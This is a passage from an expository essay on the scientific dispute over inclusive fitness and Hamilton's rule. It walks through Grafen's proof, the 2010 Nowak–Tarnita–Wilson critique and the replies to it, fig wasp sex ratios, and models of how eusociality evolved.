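The last result matters most for design because it starts from facts about gene frequencies and ends with individuals that act like rational agents. In one of Grafen's examples of how sophisticated the best strategy can be, an animal must choose between eating and hiding. Hiding gives it a payoff of 0.9. Eating gives 1.05, but if a predator is near, the animal has a one in five chance of being killed, which lowers the average payoff from eating to 0.84. It should eat unless the chance that a predator is near is more than about 71 per cent. If the rustling of the reeds carries information about the predator, the best strategy uses it, and the animal behaves as if it had worked out the probabilities correctly.

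Sickle-cell disease is consistent with these results. The allele's frequency has stopped changing even though many people are badly off. But an allele that gave all its carriers the protection that one sickle-cell copy gives, without the disease, would spread, so the condition about mutants fails and the last result does not apply.

### Control and additivity

Grafen could not use number of offspring, the quantity in Price's equation, as the quantity that social animals are designed to maximize. The equation accounts for selection after the fact, regardless of which animal controls the outcome. But an organism can be designed to maximize only something that its own actions affect, and part of an animal's offspring count depends on its neighbours' genes, which it can't change. Selection could also work against an action that raises a female's own count by one if her sisters lose several offspring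 as a result. Inclusive fitness avoids both problems.

Birch and Okasha suggest putting oneself in the animal's place. One can then sensibly ask how to behave to maximize one's inclusive fitness, but with neighbour-modulated fitness one can only ask which genes it would be good news to have.

Grafen's 2006 proof converts one way of counting into the other. It starts with each animal's own number of offspring, written as a baseline plus the effects of all the animals' actions on that number. It then regroups the effects under the animals that cause them and weights each by relatedness. For this he needed additivity, so that each effect stays the same size when it is counted under a different animal. He also assumed that an effect depends only on the actor, not, for example, on how well the recipient can use the help. The 0.4 in the sibling example breaks both assumptions, since neither sibling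 can produce it alone.

Grafen called additivity "not in general a realistic assumption" and said that nobody had settled how to define inclusive fitness without it. He still thought the proof useful for non-additive cases, because theorists often handle them by assuming that effects are small, and small effects are approximately additive.

Grafen also had to assume that all individuals face the same range of problems on average, and he gave an example in which they don't. A lone female ant, bee or wasp can have two daughters of her own, or she can help her sister have four daughters instead of two. With a weight of ¾ for her sister's daughters, she gains ¾ × 2, or 1.5, by helping and loses 2, so she should not help. But suppose each mother's daughters will build a nest together, and four daughters succeed 60 per cent of the time and two succeed 10 per cent. Counted in nests, she gains ¾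 × 0.5, or 0.375, by helping and loses 0.1, so she should help. The value of an extra daughter depends on how many sisters that daughter has, and Grafen's general method could not allow for this.

The quantity being maximized can even differ between sets of genes. For most of her genes, a woman's relatedness to her full brother is ½, but it is ¼ for genes on the X chromosome and 1 for those in mitochondria, which people inherit only from their mothers. Grafen's theorem applies to one such set of genes at a time. He expected people to act mostly in line with the genes on the ordinary chromosomes because there are far more of them.

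Even with all these assumptions, the theorem does not show that a population will reach the point where every individual does the best it can. Gene frequencies might cycle forever, as Birch and Okasha note. Lehmann and Rousset later doubted that the result had much biological importance, and others looked for maximization of inclusive fitness in models with synergy and did not find it.

### The position in 2010

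For decades before Grafen's proof, according to Levin and Grafen, most field biologists planned their experiments on the assumption that organisms look designed to maximize inclusive fitness. In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, Grafen presented his project as a bridge between these biologists and the theorists who doubted that selection maximizes fitness in any useful sense.

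Defenders of inclusive fitness often presented the general rule and the claim about design together. For example, in the first paragraph of a 2011 article, Queller praises Hamilton's approach as general and, in some versions, exact, and adds that organisms or their genes "should appear to be trying to maximize inclusive fitness".

But the slopes that make the rule general are no use for the claim about design, because they depend on how many others help, which an animal cannot control. In the sibling example, the value of helping in the regression form is −0.03 when a tenth of the population helps and +0.05 when half does, although each helper does exactly the same thing in both populations. Birch and Okasha therefore argue that putting the regression values of b and c into the definition of inclusive fitness will not extend Grafen's theorem to synergy. Grafen had proved the claim about design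 only for additive effects, for which Hamilton's rule already worked with ordinary costs and benefits.

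## 2010: The attack by Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson

*Evaluating inclusive fitness* (Woodford 2019) describes E. O. Wilson as once one of the main proponents of Hamilton's theory as an explanation for sterile workers. His enthusiasm faded as exceptions to the haplodiploidy argument accumulated. By 2005 he and Bert Hölldobler, another ant specialist, were invoking selection between groups, and the Harvard Gazette (2005) reported their speculation that it had shaped early humans too. Wilson told *The New York Times* that Hamilton's theory "was getting tattered" (Zimmer 2010).

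Wilson aired his doubts in a 2008 article, and Nowak, a mathematical biologist, contacted him after reading it. Nowak and Tarnita were already working on the mathematics of evolution and wanted to examine inclusive fitness. Tarnita had trained as a pure mathematician but became unhappy with the subject in her mid-twenties. She recalls in Quanta Magazine's *Corina Tarnita and the Deep Mathematics of Social Insects* (2020) that her adviser sent her to the library to read some unfamiliar mathematics, and she took down the only colourful book, Nowak's on evolutionary dynamics. Nowak hoped she would prove theorems for his group, but she wanted to do biology, and hearing Wilson talk about ants made her sure of it.

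*The evolution of eusociality* (2010) consists of a six-page article in *Nature* and a 43-page supplement, for which Tarnita led the work on the general mathematics. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson claim on mathematical grounds that inclusive fitness can be calculated only under strict assumptions and that Hamilton's rule almost never holds. They also claim that inclusive fitness theory is of little use, because it agrees with ordinary selection theory wherever it works and has taught biologists little about insects. Their historical claim, which is independent of the mathematical ones, is that close relatedness did not cause eusociality, and they offer another account of how it evolved.

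### A general condition for one strategy to beat another

The supplement starts with a population of fixed size N that reproduces asexually. Each individual follows strategy A or strategy B, for example helping or not helping. Offspring usually copy their parent, but with probability u they adopt one of the two strategies at random. These mutations keep either strategy from disappearing for good, so the proportions of A and B keep fluctuating. A counts as favoured if it makes up more than half of the population on average over the long run.

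Let s be 1 for an individual that follows A and 0 for one that follows B. In each time step, an individual has b expected offspring and a probability d of dying. Selection then changes the number of A individuals by the sum of s(b − d), which is their births minus their deaths. Over the long run, selection and mutation must balance, or the average mixture would keep changing. If the total number of births per time step is also constant (here 1), it follows that A is favoured when

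average of the sum of s(b − d) > u × average of the sum of s(b − 1/N)

The left side is what A gains through selection. The right side corrects for mutation, because some of the extra offspring a strategy produces mutate to the other strategy. If mutation is very rare, the right side is close to zero, and A is favoured if its followers have more births than deaths on average.

This condition holds for any strength of selection and does not include relatedness. It is also close to bookkeeping. Like the regression form of Hamilton's rule, it is general because it leaves nearly all the biology unspecified. Rousset and Lion, in *Much ado about nothing*, point out that a 2007 paper by Taylor and colleagues contains the same formula for a narrower class of models, and that the idea goes back to Price. They also note that in most cases only a computer can evaluate it.

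### Where inclusive fitness needs more assumptions

To get from this condition to an inclusive fitness calculation, Nowak and colleagues first assume weak selection. This lets them work out the strategies' effects in a population where strategy makes no difference, which is much easier to describe.

They next assume that the effects are additive and pairwise. The effect on individual i is then a sum of separate effects, one from each individual j that follows A. Call each of these effects a. The condition becomes

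average of the sum of a × s(i) × s(j) > 0

where the sum covers every pair of individuals, including each individual paired with itself. An effect counts only if the individual that causes it and the one that receives it both follow A.

This step fails when a task needs three workers. The supplement uses van Veelen's example of a rock band that sounds lousy unless all three members rehearse. Suppose three ants can finish a task only if all of them work. Each ant that works loses c, and each of the three gains b if the task succeeds. One ant's work adds nothing if only one of the others works, but it adds a total benefit of 3b if both do. One ant therefore has no fixed effect on another that could go into the sum.

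Even when effects are additive, an inclusive fitness calculation needs one more assumption. It multiplies one animal's effect on another by their relatedness, which is an average over the whole process. But the condition above contains the average of a product, which can differ from the product of two averages. Suppose two animals interact twice a day in half of all generations and never in the other half, and share a strategy only in the generations when they interact. On average they interact once a day and share a strategy half the time, so the product of the averages is 0.5. But the average of the product is (2 × 1 + 0 × 0)/2, or 1.

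The two calculations agree if the pattern of interaction never changes. If it does change, they still agree provided that any two individuals interact either fully or not at all, and that everyone competes equally with everyone else to reproduce. In that case, one can use the relatedness of those who interact. The supplement gives a model that meets neither requirement. Each individual has two tags, interacts more strongly with those who share more of them, and sometimes copies both the tags and the strategy of a successful individual. The strength of an interaction and the similarity of the partners then vary together, and no single relatedness value can represent both.

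Nowak and colleagues expect that theorists could rescue the method by defining new kinds of relatedness, such as relatedness among three individuals. They object that choosing the right kind would require knowing the full model, and by then one could do the ordinary calculation instead. Rousset and Lion answer that inclusive fitness theory already had approximations for synergy and a version for more complicated populations. The supplement therefore shows that the basic calculation has limits, which its users mostly knew about. Whether the whole theory has the same limits depends on which extensions count as part of it.

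The claim that inclusive fitness needs weak selection also needs qualifying. In a large population with additive effects on offspring, Hamilton's rule is exact even if helping has big effects, and Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson accept a result of this kind in a footnote in their supplement. In a small population, competition can make the effects non-additive. Suppose two animals compete for a place with chances proportional to their payoffs, and each has a payoff of 1. Help that adds 1 to one animal's payoff raises its chance from 1/2 to 2/3. If that animal already has a payoff of 2, the same help raises its chance only from 2/3 to 3/4. This problem matters in practice for insects. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* notes that most inclusive fitness models still assume very weak selection, although some simple insect societies have effective populations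 as small as 100. In populations that small, chance often eliminates mutations with slight effects, so mutations with larger effects matter more.

### Animals in a ring

To show that Hamilton's rule can fail even when all these assumptions hold, the supplement imagines N animals in a ring. A helper pays c for each of its two neighbours to receive b. At each step a random animal dies, and its two neighbours compete to fill the gap with an offspring. Under weak selection, helping is favoured if

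b/c > (2N − 4)/(N − 4)

In a ring of N = 100 individuals, helping spreads only if b is at least 2.04 times c. But the relatedness between neighbours is (N − 5)/(N + 1), or 0.94, so under rb > c helping should spread once b is 1.06 times c.

The short calculation is wrong because it leaves out competition. A helped neighbour competes more strongly with the animal three places away from the helper, which is also likely to be a relative. The helper competes less strongly with the animals two places away. A full inclusive fitness calculation weights the effects on all seven animals by relatedness and gives the correct threshold. The supplement uses this example to argue that inclusive fitness is harder to measure than field biologists assume.

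In a slightly different version of the ring, an animal first reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. Relatedness is exactly the same as before, but helping never evolves, however large b is. A biologist therefore could not predict from relatedness alone which of the two populations would have helpers.

Rousset and Lion object that b and c in Hamilton's rule should be changes in the number of surviving offspring after all competition, not payoffs before it, so the ring is no counterexample. They are right about the rule as most theorists use it, but the example is still a fair warning to anyone who estimates b from the food a helper delivers. In their supplement, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson also reject the regression form, because its costs and benefits may themselves depend on relatedness and so no longer separate one influence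 from another. The heading "Hamilton's rule almost never holds" in the *Nature* paper is thus a claim about payoffs, and is false of the regression form.

### The case that the theory is useless

Whenever an inclusive fitness calculation is possible, ordinary selection theory gives the same answer. Nowak and colleagues ask why anyone should then keep inclusive fitness, the less general method. They compare it to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits to make an Earth-centred model fit.

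The comparison is incomplete because the 2010 paper does not discuss design, which was the main reason for preferring inclusive fitness to neighbour-modulated fitness. The supplement does, however, define inclusive fitness correctly and warn against the textbook definition that counts offspring twice.

Nowak and colleagues call the theory's empirical output over forty years "meagre". They grant that it inspired countless measurements of kinship and many hypotheses about conflict within colonies, but say it contributed almost nothing to what biologists discovered over the same period about castes, communication and colony life cycles. They add that nobody had ever tested the theory properly, which would require working out the inclusive fitness formula for a particular case and then measuring every quantity in it.

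The supplement re-examines three studies that supporters had cited:

- Hughes and colleagues (2008) found that in the older lineages of eusocial ants, bees and wasps, queens mate with a single male, which makes their daughters close relatives. The supplement objects that they did not compare these lineages with solitary species. Females of those species may also mate once, since long mating trips expose them to predators.
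- Schneider and Bilde (2008) found that young spiders of the species *Stegodyphus lineatus* extract more food from shared prey in groups of siblings than in mixed groups. They suggested that the spiders hold back costly digestive enzymes among strangers. The supplement replies that mixed groups don't occur in nature, so the spiders have had no chance to adapt to them and may simply work together badly.
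- Griffin and West (2003) found that in birds and mammals whose young stay to help, species with closer kinship tend to show more helping. The supplement proposes that the young stay because nest sites are scarce and they may inherit one.

These alternatives are reasonable, but the supplement does not test them either. An expected inheritance is a better explanation for why a young bird stays at home than for why help should increase with kinship. To explain that increase, the supplement suggests that helpers in some species move between nests and divide their help among them.

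The complaints are also in some tension with each other. Nowak and colleagues say that inclusive fitness makes no predictions of its own, because ordinary selection theory makes the same ones. If so, no field study could favour ordinary selection theory over inclusive fitness. Field studies can still show whether thinking about relatedness leads biologists to ask good questions.

### Nests instead of relatedness

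The historical argument begins with haplodiploidy. In the 1960s and 1970s, almost all the groups known to have evolved eusociality were ants, bees and wasps, so Hamilton's argument about sisters looked convincing, although termites never fitted it. Biologists then discovered eusocial beetles, shrimps and mole rats, none of them haplodiploid, and the statistical association disappeared. None of the roughly 70,000 known species of parasitic wasps and their allies, or of the 4,000 sawflies and horntails, is eusocial, although all are haplodiploid.

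The *Nature* paper itself says that researchers on social insects had already abandoned the haplodiploidy hypothesis by 2010. Rousset and Lion add that Wilson had given haplodiploidy a "central" role in his 1975 book *Sociobiology*, whereas Hamilton had warned in 1972 against overemphasizing it. The rarity of eusociality among close relatives shows that relatedness is not enough. This is consistent with Hamilton's rule, which also requires a large enough benefit and a small enough cost.

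Nowak and colleagues think the decisive factor was a nest worth defending. In every surviving group with simple eusocial colonies, the animals build or occupy a nest that they can guard. Some beetles look after their larvae without a nest by leading them to fungi, but care of that sort has never been known to give rise to eusociality. The proposed history has five stages:

1. Animals form groups, for example because nest sites are clustered or because parents and offspring stay together.
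2. Ordinary selection on individuals produces traits that happen to make colony life easier, above all a defensible nest and prolonged care of the larvae.
3. A mutation stops some of the offspring from leaving.
4. Selection acts on the new traits that arise when colony members interact.
5. Competition between colonies shapes elaborate castes and life cycles.

The evidence for the second stage includes experiments in which researchers forced normally solitary *Ceratina* and *Lasioglossum* bees to live together. The bees divided up foraging, tunnelling and guarding. A solitary bee moves on to the next task when one is finished, even if another bee finished it. To form a simple colony, such a species needs only a mutation that cancels an existing behaviour. Nobody had found a gene of this kind for eusociality. The closest parallels were changes in the genes that control wing growth, which gave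 ants their wingless workers, and a fire ant gene whose variants weaken the workers' ability to recognize strangers.

### The model of a daughter who stays

The supplement also models the third stage. A solitary female produces b₀ offspring per day and dies with probability d₀ each day, so her type grows at the rate b₀ − d₀. Each daughter of a mutant stays at the nest with probability q and becomes a worker that never breeds. The other daughters leave and found their own nests. Workers don't affect the queen's birth or death rate until the colony, counting the queen, reaches size m. From then on, the queen has a higher birth rate b and a lower death rate d, because she can stay at home and lay eggs while the workers forage.

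In the simplest version, with asexual insects, the mutant type can outgrow the solitary one only if

b > k × (b₀ − d₀ + d)

where k depends on the colony size at which the advantages begin:

| Colony size m | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 2 | 9 | 28 | about 76 | about 196 |

In the numerical example, a solitary female produces one surviving egg every other day (b₀ = 0.5) and lives ten days on average (d₀ = 0.1). A queen with two workers lives ten times as long (d = 0.01). Since m is 3, her birth rate must exceed 9 × (0.5 − 0.1 + 0.01), or 3.69. Nowak and colleagues set it at 4, eight times the solitary rate, and report that a sevenfold increase would be too small.

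Even when the threshold is met, q, the probability that a daughter stays, must be neither too low nor too high. If few daughters stay, colonies rarely reach the size at which workers help, and if nearly all stay, too few leave to found new colonies. In a version of the model that adds crowding and the deaths of workers, the eusocial type outcompetes the solitary type when q is between 0.36 and 0.9.

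A further version includes sex and haplodiploidy. Only females with two copies of the mutant allele ever stay, and the outcome can depend on how common the allele is to begin with:

| Chance that such a daughter stays | Allele starts rare | Allele starts common |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.26 | disappears | disappears |
| 0.26 to 0.7 | disappears | takes over |
| 0.7 to 0.88 | takes over | takes over |
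| Above 0.88 | coexists with the solitary allele | coexists with the solitary allele |

The first females with two copies of the allele must have mothers with only one. Half of such a mother's daughters can never stay, so her colony grows slowly. Once the allele is common, most mothers have two copies and no longer have this disadvantage. Eusociality is therefore harder to evolve than to maintain, which would help to explain why, as Tarnita said in the Harvard Gazette's *The ties that bind* (2010), it has arisen only some 10 to 20 times.

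Much of the difficulty comes from assuming that the first worker doesn't help at all. If one worker were enough to provide the full advantages, k would be 2, and the queen's birth rate would need to exceed only 0.82, less than twice the solitary rate. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson rightly conclude in their supplement that biologists should measure how a queen's egg-laying and lifespan change as her colony grows.

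Its other conclusion, that relatedness does not drive the evolution of eusociality, does not follow, because the model never varies relatedness. The argument is that if the allele arose in thousands of solitary species, the queens' birth and death rates would decide where it spread, since relatedness would be the same in all of them. In Zimmer's article, Francis Ratnieks, a bee specialist, compared this to a health study that concludes diet is unimportant after following people who exercise different amounts but all eat the same diet. Workers in the model also help their own mother, who carries the allele. If they helped random queens instead, nearly all the benefit would go to queens without it, and a rare allele for staying would die out. In *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) denied that the model refutes kin selection theory. In *Nowak et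 al. reply*, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2011) say that they never argued that relatedness is unimportant.

### Workers as parts of the queen

Biologists who use inclusive fitness theory ask why a worker gives up her own offspring. Nowak and colleagues would instead ask whether queens that carry an allele for eusociality leave more descendants than solitary females do. A worker's properties depend on the queen's genes and on the sperm the queen has stored, so they describe workers in the supplement as "robots" that the queen builds in order to reproduce. On this view, selection acts on queens, each colony is an extension of its queen, and a worker's sterility is not altruistic.

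This is close to Darwin's comparison with sterile flowers, and it suits colonies whose workers cannot breed. It is less convincing for the many species in which workers lay male eggs and so compete with the queen, which a wing cannot do. The model omits this conflict by assuming that daughters who stay never reproduce.

If workers are parts of the queen, they need no quantity of their own to maximize, but the *Nature* paper does not say what the queen or anything else is designed to maximize. In 2011, Nowak and colleagues wrote that nothing supports the claim that evolution maximizes inclusive fitness, and that nobody had stated clearly what is supposed to be maximized and in which process. Grafen had published such a statement in 2006, but only for additive effects.

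## 2011 to 2015: The reply by 137 scientists and the evidence on both sides

On 24 March 2011 *Nature* printed five letters criticizing the paper by Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, along with their answer. The first letter, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* by Abbot, Abe, Alcock and colleagues (2011), had 137 authors, including many of the best-known researchers on animal behaviour. Woodford takes the number as a sign of how much the paper had upset biologists and how central Hamilton's theory still was. The number is good evidence of what much of the field believed, but not of whether a theorem needs additivity. Nobody collected signatures on the other side, and the summer before, The New York Times (2010) had described biologists as "sharply divided", with some praising the paper.

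### Three points against the 2010 paper

Abbot and colleagues first reject the contrast between inclusive fitness theory and "standard natural selection theory". In their view, natural selection explains why organisms look designed, and inclusive fitness theory explains what the design is for, because selection adapts organisms as if to maximize their inclusive fitness. They are not surprised that the theory makes the same predictions as other methods, since it is based on population genetics.

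Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson agreed with their critics about the predictions, and had proved that the two methods give the same condition wherever both work. They disagreed about how often both work, and about whether a second method that gives the same answer is worth having. Abbot and colleagues defend the second method by appealing to design, which the 2010 paper did not discuss. Rousset and Lion defend it by responding to the comparison with epicycles. They point out that Copernicus needed epicycles too, and that the Sun-centred and Earth-centred systems are logically equivalent descriptions of the planets' motions. The Sun-centred system is better because it gives a single explanation for things that otherwise look like coincidences, and they think Hamilton's rule does the same for social behaviour.

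Second, Abbot and colleagues argue that inclusive fitness needs none of the "stringent" assumptions listed in 2010, such as weak selection, additivity and interactions in pairs. They say it is as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself, because it only divides selection into a direct part, through an animal's own reproduction, and an indirect part, through its relatives.

This is true of the regression form of Hamilton's rule. But the 2010 proof was about the effects of particular actions, such as what one ant's work adds to another ant's offspring, and Nowak and colleagues had rejected the regression form separately in the supplement. Abbot and colleagues therefore defended a different version of the theory and did not find a mistake in the proof. In reply, Nowak and colleagues repeat that the rule almost never holds if costs and benefits are properties of individual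 actions, and that the redefined costs and benefits depend on the whole system. They add that no version of the rule can describe how a population changes over time. In the example of siblings with a bonus for mutual help, slopes measured when a tenth of the population helps would not predict that helping spreads once half of it does.

Abbot and colleagues assert both full generality and as-if maximization, and call the subject of both claims inclusive fitness. But the slopes that make the rule general do not help to establish the claim about design, which Grafen, one of the signatories, had proved only for additive effects. Later defenders were more careful. In *What is inclusive fitness theory*, Marshall (2016), another signatory, separates Hamilton's exact result from his less formal claim about maximization, and notes that inclusive fitness theorists themselves disagree about the second.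 By 2019, Levin and Grafen treated it as uncontested that other quantities predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models.

Third, Abbot and colleagues dispute the claim that inclusive fitness does "not provide any additional biological insight". In the 2010 paper, those words describe the calculation. If two methods lead to the same condition, we learn nothing new by working through the second. The paper separately complained that forty years of fieldwork based on the theory had produced "meagre" results on eusociality. Abbot and colleagues respond with successes from a wider field, including cooperation, spite and the numbers of sons and daughters that animals produce. Most of these have little to do with the origin of worker castes. They became more relevant when Nowak and colleagues widened their claim and wrote that the theory was neither useful nor necessary for explaining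 "eusociality or other phenomena".

### Sons and daughters in a fig

The main evidence in the letter concerns sex allocation, which is how parents divide their effort between sons and daughters. According to Abbot and colleagues, the theory explains up to 96 per cent of the variance in comparisons across species and 66 per cent within species, whereas the average study in ecology and evolution explains 5.4 per cent. This comparison favours the theory because it sets the best results in one field against the average in another, but few theories in biology have results like these.

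In a large population that mates at random, parents should put equal effort into sons and daughters, since whichever sex is scarcer has more offspring on average. In 1967 Hamilton noticed that many small insects produce far more daughters than this argument predicts, and he explained the excess by what he called local mate competition.

In fig wasps, for example, one or a few females enter a fig and lay their eggs. The young mate with each other inside it, and only the mated daughters leave to find new figs. If one female has the fig to herself, her sons compete only with their brothers for mates, so she needs just enough sons to mate with all her daughters, and any more are wasted.

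With two unrelated females, a son can also take matings from the other family. Suppose each female lays 20 eggs, and the second lays 5 sons and 15 daughters. The table shows the first female's score with different numbers of sons. Her score is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with, since her genes reach the next generation through both.

| Her sons | Her daughters | Females her sons mate with | Score |
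|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1/6 of 34, or 5.7 | 24.7 |
| 5 | 15 | 1/2 of 30, or 15 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 2/3 of 25, or 16.7 | 26.7 |

A female whose neighbour has 5 sons does best by also having 5. If both females had 10 sons, each would score 20, and either could raise her score to 23.3 by switching to 5.

For n females, suppose that all but one lay a share s of sons, and the remaining one lays a share x. Her score per egg is

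(1 − x) + x/[x + (n − 1)s] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − s)]

The first term is her daughters. The second is her sons' share of the matings, multiplied by the number of females available. Hamilton looked for an "unbeatable" sex ratio, one that no female can improve on if all the others use it. Setting the slope of the score to zero at x = s gives (n − 1)(1 − s) = (n + 1)s, and therefore

s = (n − 1)/2n

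The formula gives zero per cent sons for a lone female, which in practice means only as many as mating requires. It gives 25 per cent for two females, 37.5 per cent for four, and close to 50 per cent for many. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* reports typical values of about 10 per cent for one female, 25 per cent for two and 40 per cent for four, levelling off at around 50 per cent.

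The agreement is a little less exact than it looks, because the simple formula ignores inbreeding. Fig wasps have the same sex determination as ants and bees, and *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* explains that inbreeding makes their mothers more closely related to daughters but not to sons. This favours even more daughters. If every fig in a population held two females, the corrected prediction would be 21 per cent sons, and with four females it would be 35 per cent.

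The wasps may also get close to the best sex ratio without counting their neighbours. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, let females of five species lay for one hour and then killed them. Between 66 and 70 per cent of the offspring were male, compared with between 14 and 21 per cent when females laid for their whole lives. Females lay mostly sons first and daughters later, so when crowding in a fig makes each female lay fewer eggs, the proportion of sons rises automatically. Selection could have shaped this habit because it works well under local mate competition. But the match between formula and data is not evidence that a wasp works out the best sex ratio for each fig.

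### What the sex ratios can settle

The calculation for the wasps counts daughters and mates, and uses neither relatedness nor inclusive fitness. That supports Nowak and colleagues, who say in their answer that a precise understanding of sex ratios rests on population genetics and does not require inclusive fitness theory. Zimmer (2011), in *Inclusive Fitness*, found it odd that they neither explained this nor cited anyone who had, given the thousands of papers that connect sex ratios to inclusive fitness.

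Thinking about relatives does suggest further questions, though. If the females sharing a host are sisters, each one's sons compete with her nephews for mates, so she gains less from having sons. *Adjustment of sex allocation to co-foundress number and kinship* compares an inclusive fitness model with 123 broods of the parasitic wasp *Goniozus nephantidis*, each laid by one to eight females, some of them sisters. The curves fitted to these data give about 31 per cent sons for four unrelated females and 14 per cent for four sisters. The difference is in the expected direction, but its size is uncertain, because both fits included the lone females, yet one curve gives them 26 per cent sons and the other 12 per cent.

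A biologist could derive the effect of sisterhood by counting gene copies directly, as well as by inclusive fitness. Abbot and colleagues can't object to this, since they say the methods give identical predictions. Bourke (2011), in *The validity and value of inclusive fitness theory*, credits the theory with "unique" predictions that researchers have confirmed. This is easiest to accept as a historical claim that people using the theory thought of these predictions first. That is important evidence that the theory has been useful, but it doesn't help decide whether the 2010 proof is right.

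The results do count against one practical conclusion that Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson drew from the proof, that real populations were unlikely to meet the assumptions of inclusive fitness theory. In their answer, they repeated that they knew of no exact test in an animal population. Jerry Coyne, another signatory, replied in *Big dust-up about kin selection* (2011), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, that biologists had amply confirmed the predictions about wasps without "exact" calculations. Rousset and Lion argue similarly that nobody thinks testing gravity requires measuring every force on a planet separately. Researchers on sex ratios usually use the weak-selection version of the theory, which everyone agrees is an approximation. Its success suggests that the approximation is close enough, at least for this trait.

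Sex ratios also give the claim about design one of its best cases. A wasp that lays the unbeatable proportion of sons is doing as well as she can, given what the other wasps do. But her success depends on a trait that varies continuously, so selection can adjust it in small steps. Sex ratios provide little evidence about the harder cases of the rock band and the ants that can finish a task only in threes.

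### Full siblings and the first workers

Two of the other letters were about the biology of eusociality. Herre and Wcislo objected to the treatment of sweat bees, a family with both solitary and social species. Nowak and colleagues conceded one error. They had written as if all the relevant insects feed their larvae gradually, but these bees stock each cell with food in advance. They said the error did not affect their argument because the bees still guard the cells and often open them to clean out waste.

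The more serious challenge came from Boomsma and eight colleagues, who argued that eusociality had evolved only in families of full siblings. Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, had explained why this should matter. Imagine a young female who can either breed or stay at home and help her parents produce more young. If her parents mate only with each other for life, her siblings are related to her by one half on average, and so are her own offspring. Relatedness then cancels out of the comparison. She does better to stay if she adds even slightly more siblings than the number of offspring she gives up, as long as the advantage lasts. (It may look as if rb > c requires twice as many. But the extra young belong to both her mother and her father, so the benefit counts once for each.)

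If two males father equal shares of the brood, her average relatedness to siblings falls to 3/8, and she must add more than four siblings for every three offspring she gives up. With many fathers, it falls to 1/4, and she must add more than two siblings for every offspring. A small advantage in raising siblings, which would be enough under monogamy, is far too small in these cases.

Hughes and colleagues had provided the main evidence in 2008, in the study that the 2010 supplement criticized. They collected data on how often females mate in 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants, placed the species on an evolutionary tree, and inferred the most likely mating habit at eight of the nine known origins of eusociality in these insects. In all eight, the ancestral females mated with a single male. The least certain result was for the group that includes paper wasps and hornets, with an estimated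 4.3 per cent chance that the ancestral habit was different. Multiple mating, as in honeybees, always evolved later.

They also looked at whether workers in each species could still mate, and so could leave to start their own families. Workers could not mate in any species whose queens regularly had more than two effective mates. In lineages where workers lost the ability to mate and queens evolved multiple mating, the workers' loss came first or at about the same time. This fits the idea that close relatedness is needed for workers to stay, but matters less once they can no longer leave to start their own families.

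The supplement objected that the study left out solitary species. Wilson had already raised this objection in 2008, according to Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*. The gap is real, because the strength of the result depends on how common single mating is among solitary species. If nine out of ten solitary species in these groups also mate only once, eight origins scattered at random would all fall in such species 43 per cent of the time, and the result would mean little. If only half do, the chance is about 0.4 per cent. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether single mating came before eusociality or evolved along with it.

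The second test avoids this problem because it compares eusocial species with one another, but its result has another possible explanation. Nowak and colleagues noted in 2010 that genetic diversity helps some colonies resist disease or keep the nest at a steady temperature. These benefits may be greatest in large colonies with specialized workers. If so, the order of events would be the same even if relatedness had little to do with it.

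Later models showed that monogamy does not always favour helpers. Nonacs (2019), in *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role*, describes two models from 2011 that seemed almost identical but reached opposite conclusions. Helping usually spread faster in Nonacs's model if females mated with several males, whereas monogamy helped it spread in Fromhage and Kokko's. The results differed because Nonacs assumed that a surviving helper would take over the nest and breed when the mother died, while Fromhage and Kokko assumed that the group would die with her. Replacing either model's assumption with the other's reversed its result.

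Field data are mixed as well. Nonacs cites studies in which helpers met Hamilton's condition, but also several insect species in which helpers gained significantly less than they could have expected from leaving to breed. These helpers may have little choice. In the bee *Megalopta genalis*, mothers seem to make some daughters into helpers by controlling how much they are fed as larvae. If mothers can impose helping, the daughters' relatedness to their siblings no longer decides whether they help.

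### Varying relatedness in the 2010 model

The 2010 model of a daughter who stays at the nest could not show whether relatedness matters, because it always kept relatives together. In *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (2015), Liao, Rong and Queller modified the simplest version of the model, with asexual insects, so that it did not always keep relatives together.

In their version, each daughter remains with her own mother with probability r and otherwise joins a random one. Her genes then determine whether she stays to work or leaves to breed. Because an asexual daughter is genetically identical to her mother, r is also the average relatedness between a potential worker and the queen she would help. At r = 1 this is the original model, in which helpers had to raise the queen's birth rate eightfold for eusociality to evolve. The required increase grew as r fell, and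 at r = 0 eusociality failed to evolve even if helpers raised the queen's birth rate a thousandfold.

Liao and colleagues next modelled a case in which the queen's genes determined whether her daughters worked in her nest. Eusociality evolved much more easily in this case, and low relatedness made it even easier, since a queen loses little when unrelated females give up breeding for her. At every relatedness below 1, there were conditions in which queens favoured helping and daughters did not. Workers can therefore have interests of their own, contrary to their description as the queen's "robots".

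Liao and colleagues' last set of changes tested how hard it is for eusociality to evolve. In the main 2010 example, a first worker contributed nothing until a second joined her, and daughters kept staying even when the colony was large enough. If one worker gave half the benefit of two, a threefold increase in the queen's birth rate was enough for eusociality to evolve. If daughters instead stayed only while the colony was small, a sixfold increase was enough. Liao and colleagues then combined both changes and let workers affect only the queen's birth rate. By a simple inclusive fitness argument, two workers should break even when they raise this rate from 0.5 to 1.5, because each adds the 0.5 she would have produced alone. In the model, eusociality did not evolve at 1.5 but did at 1.6.

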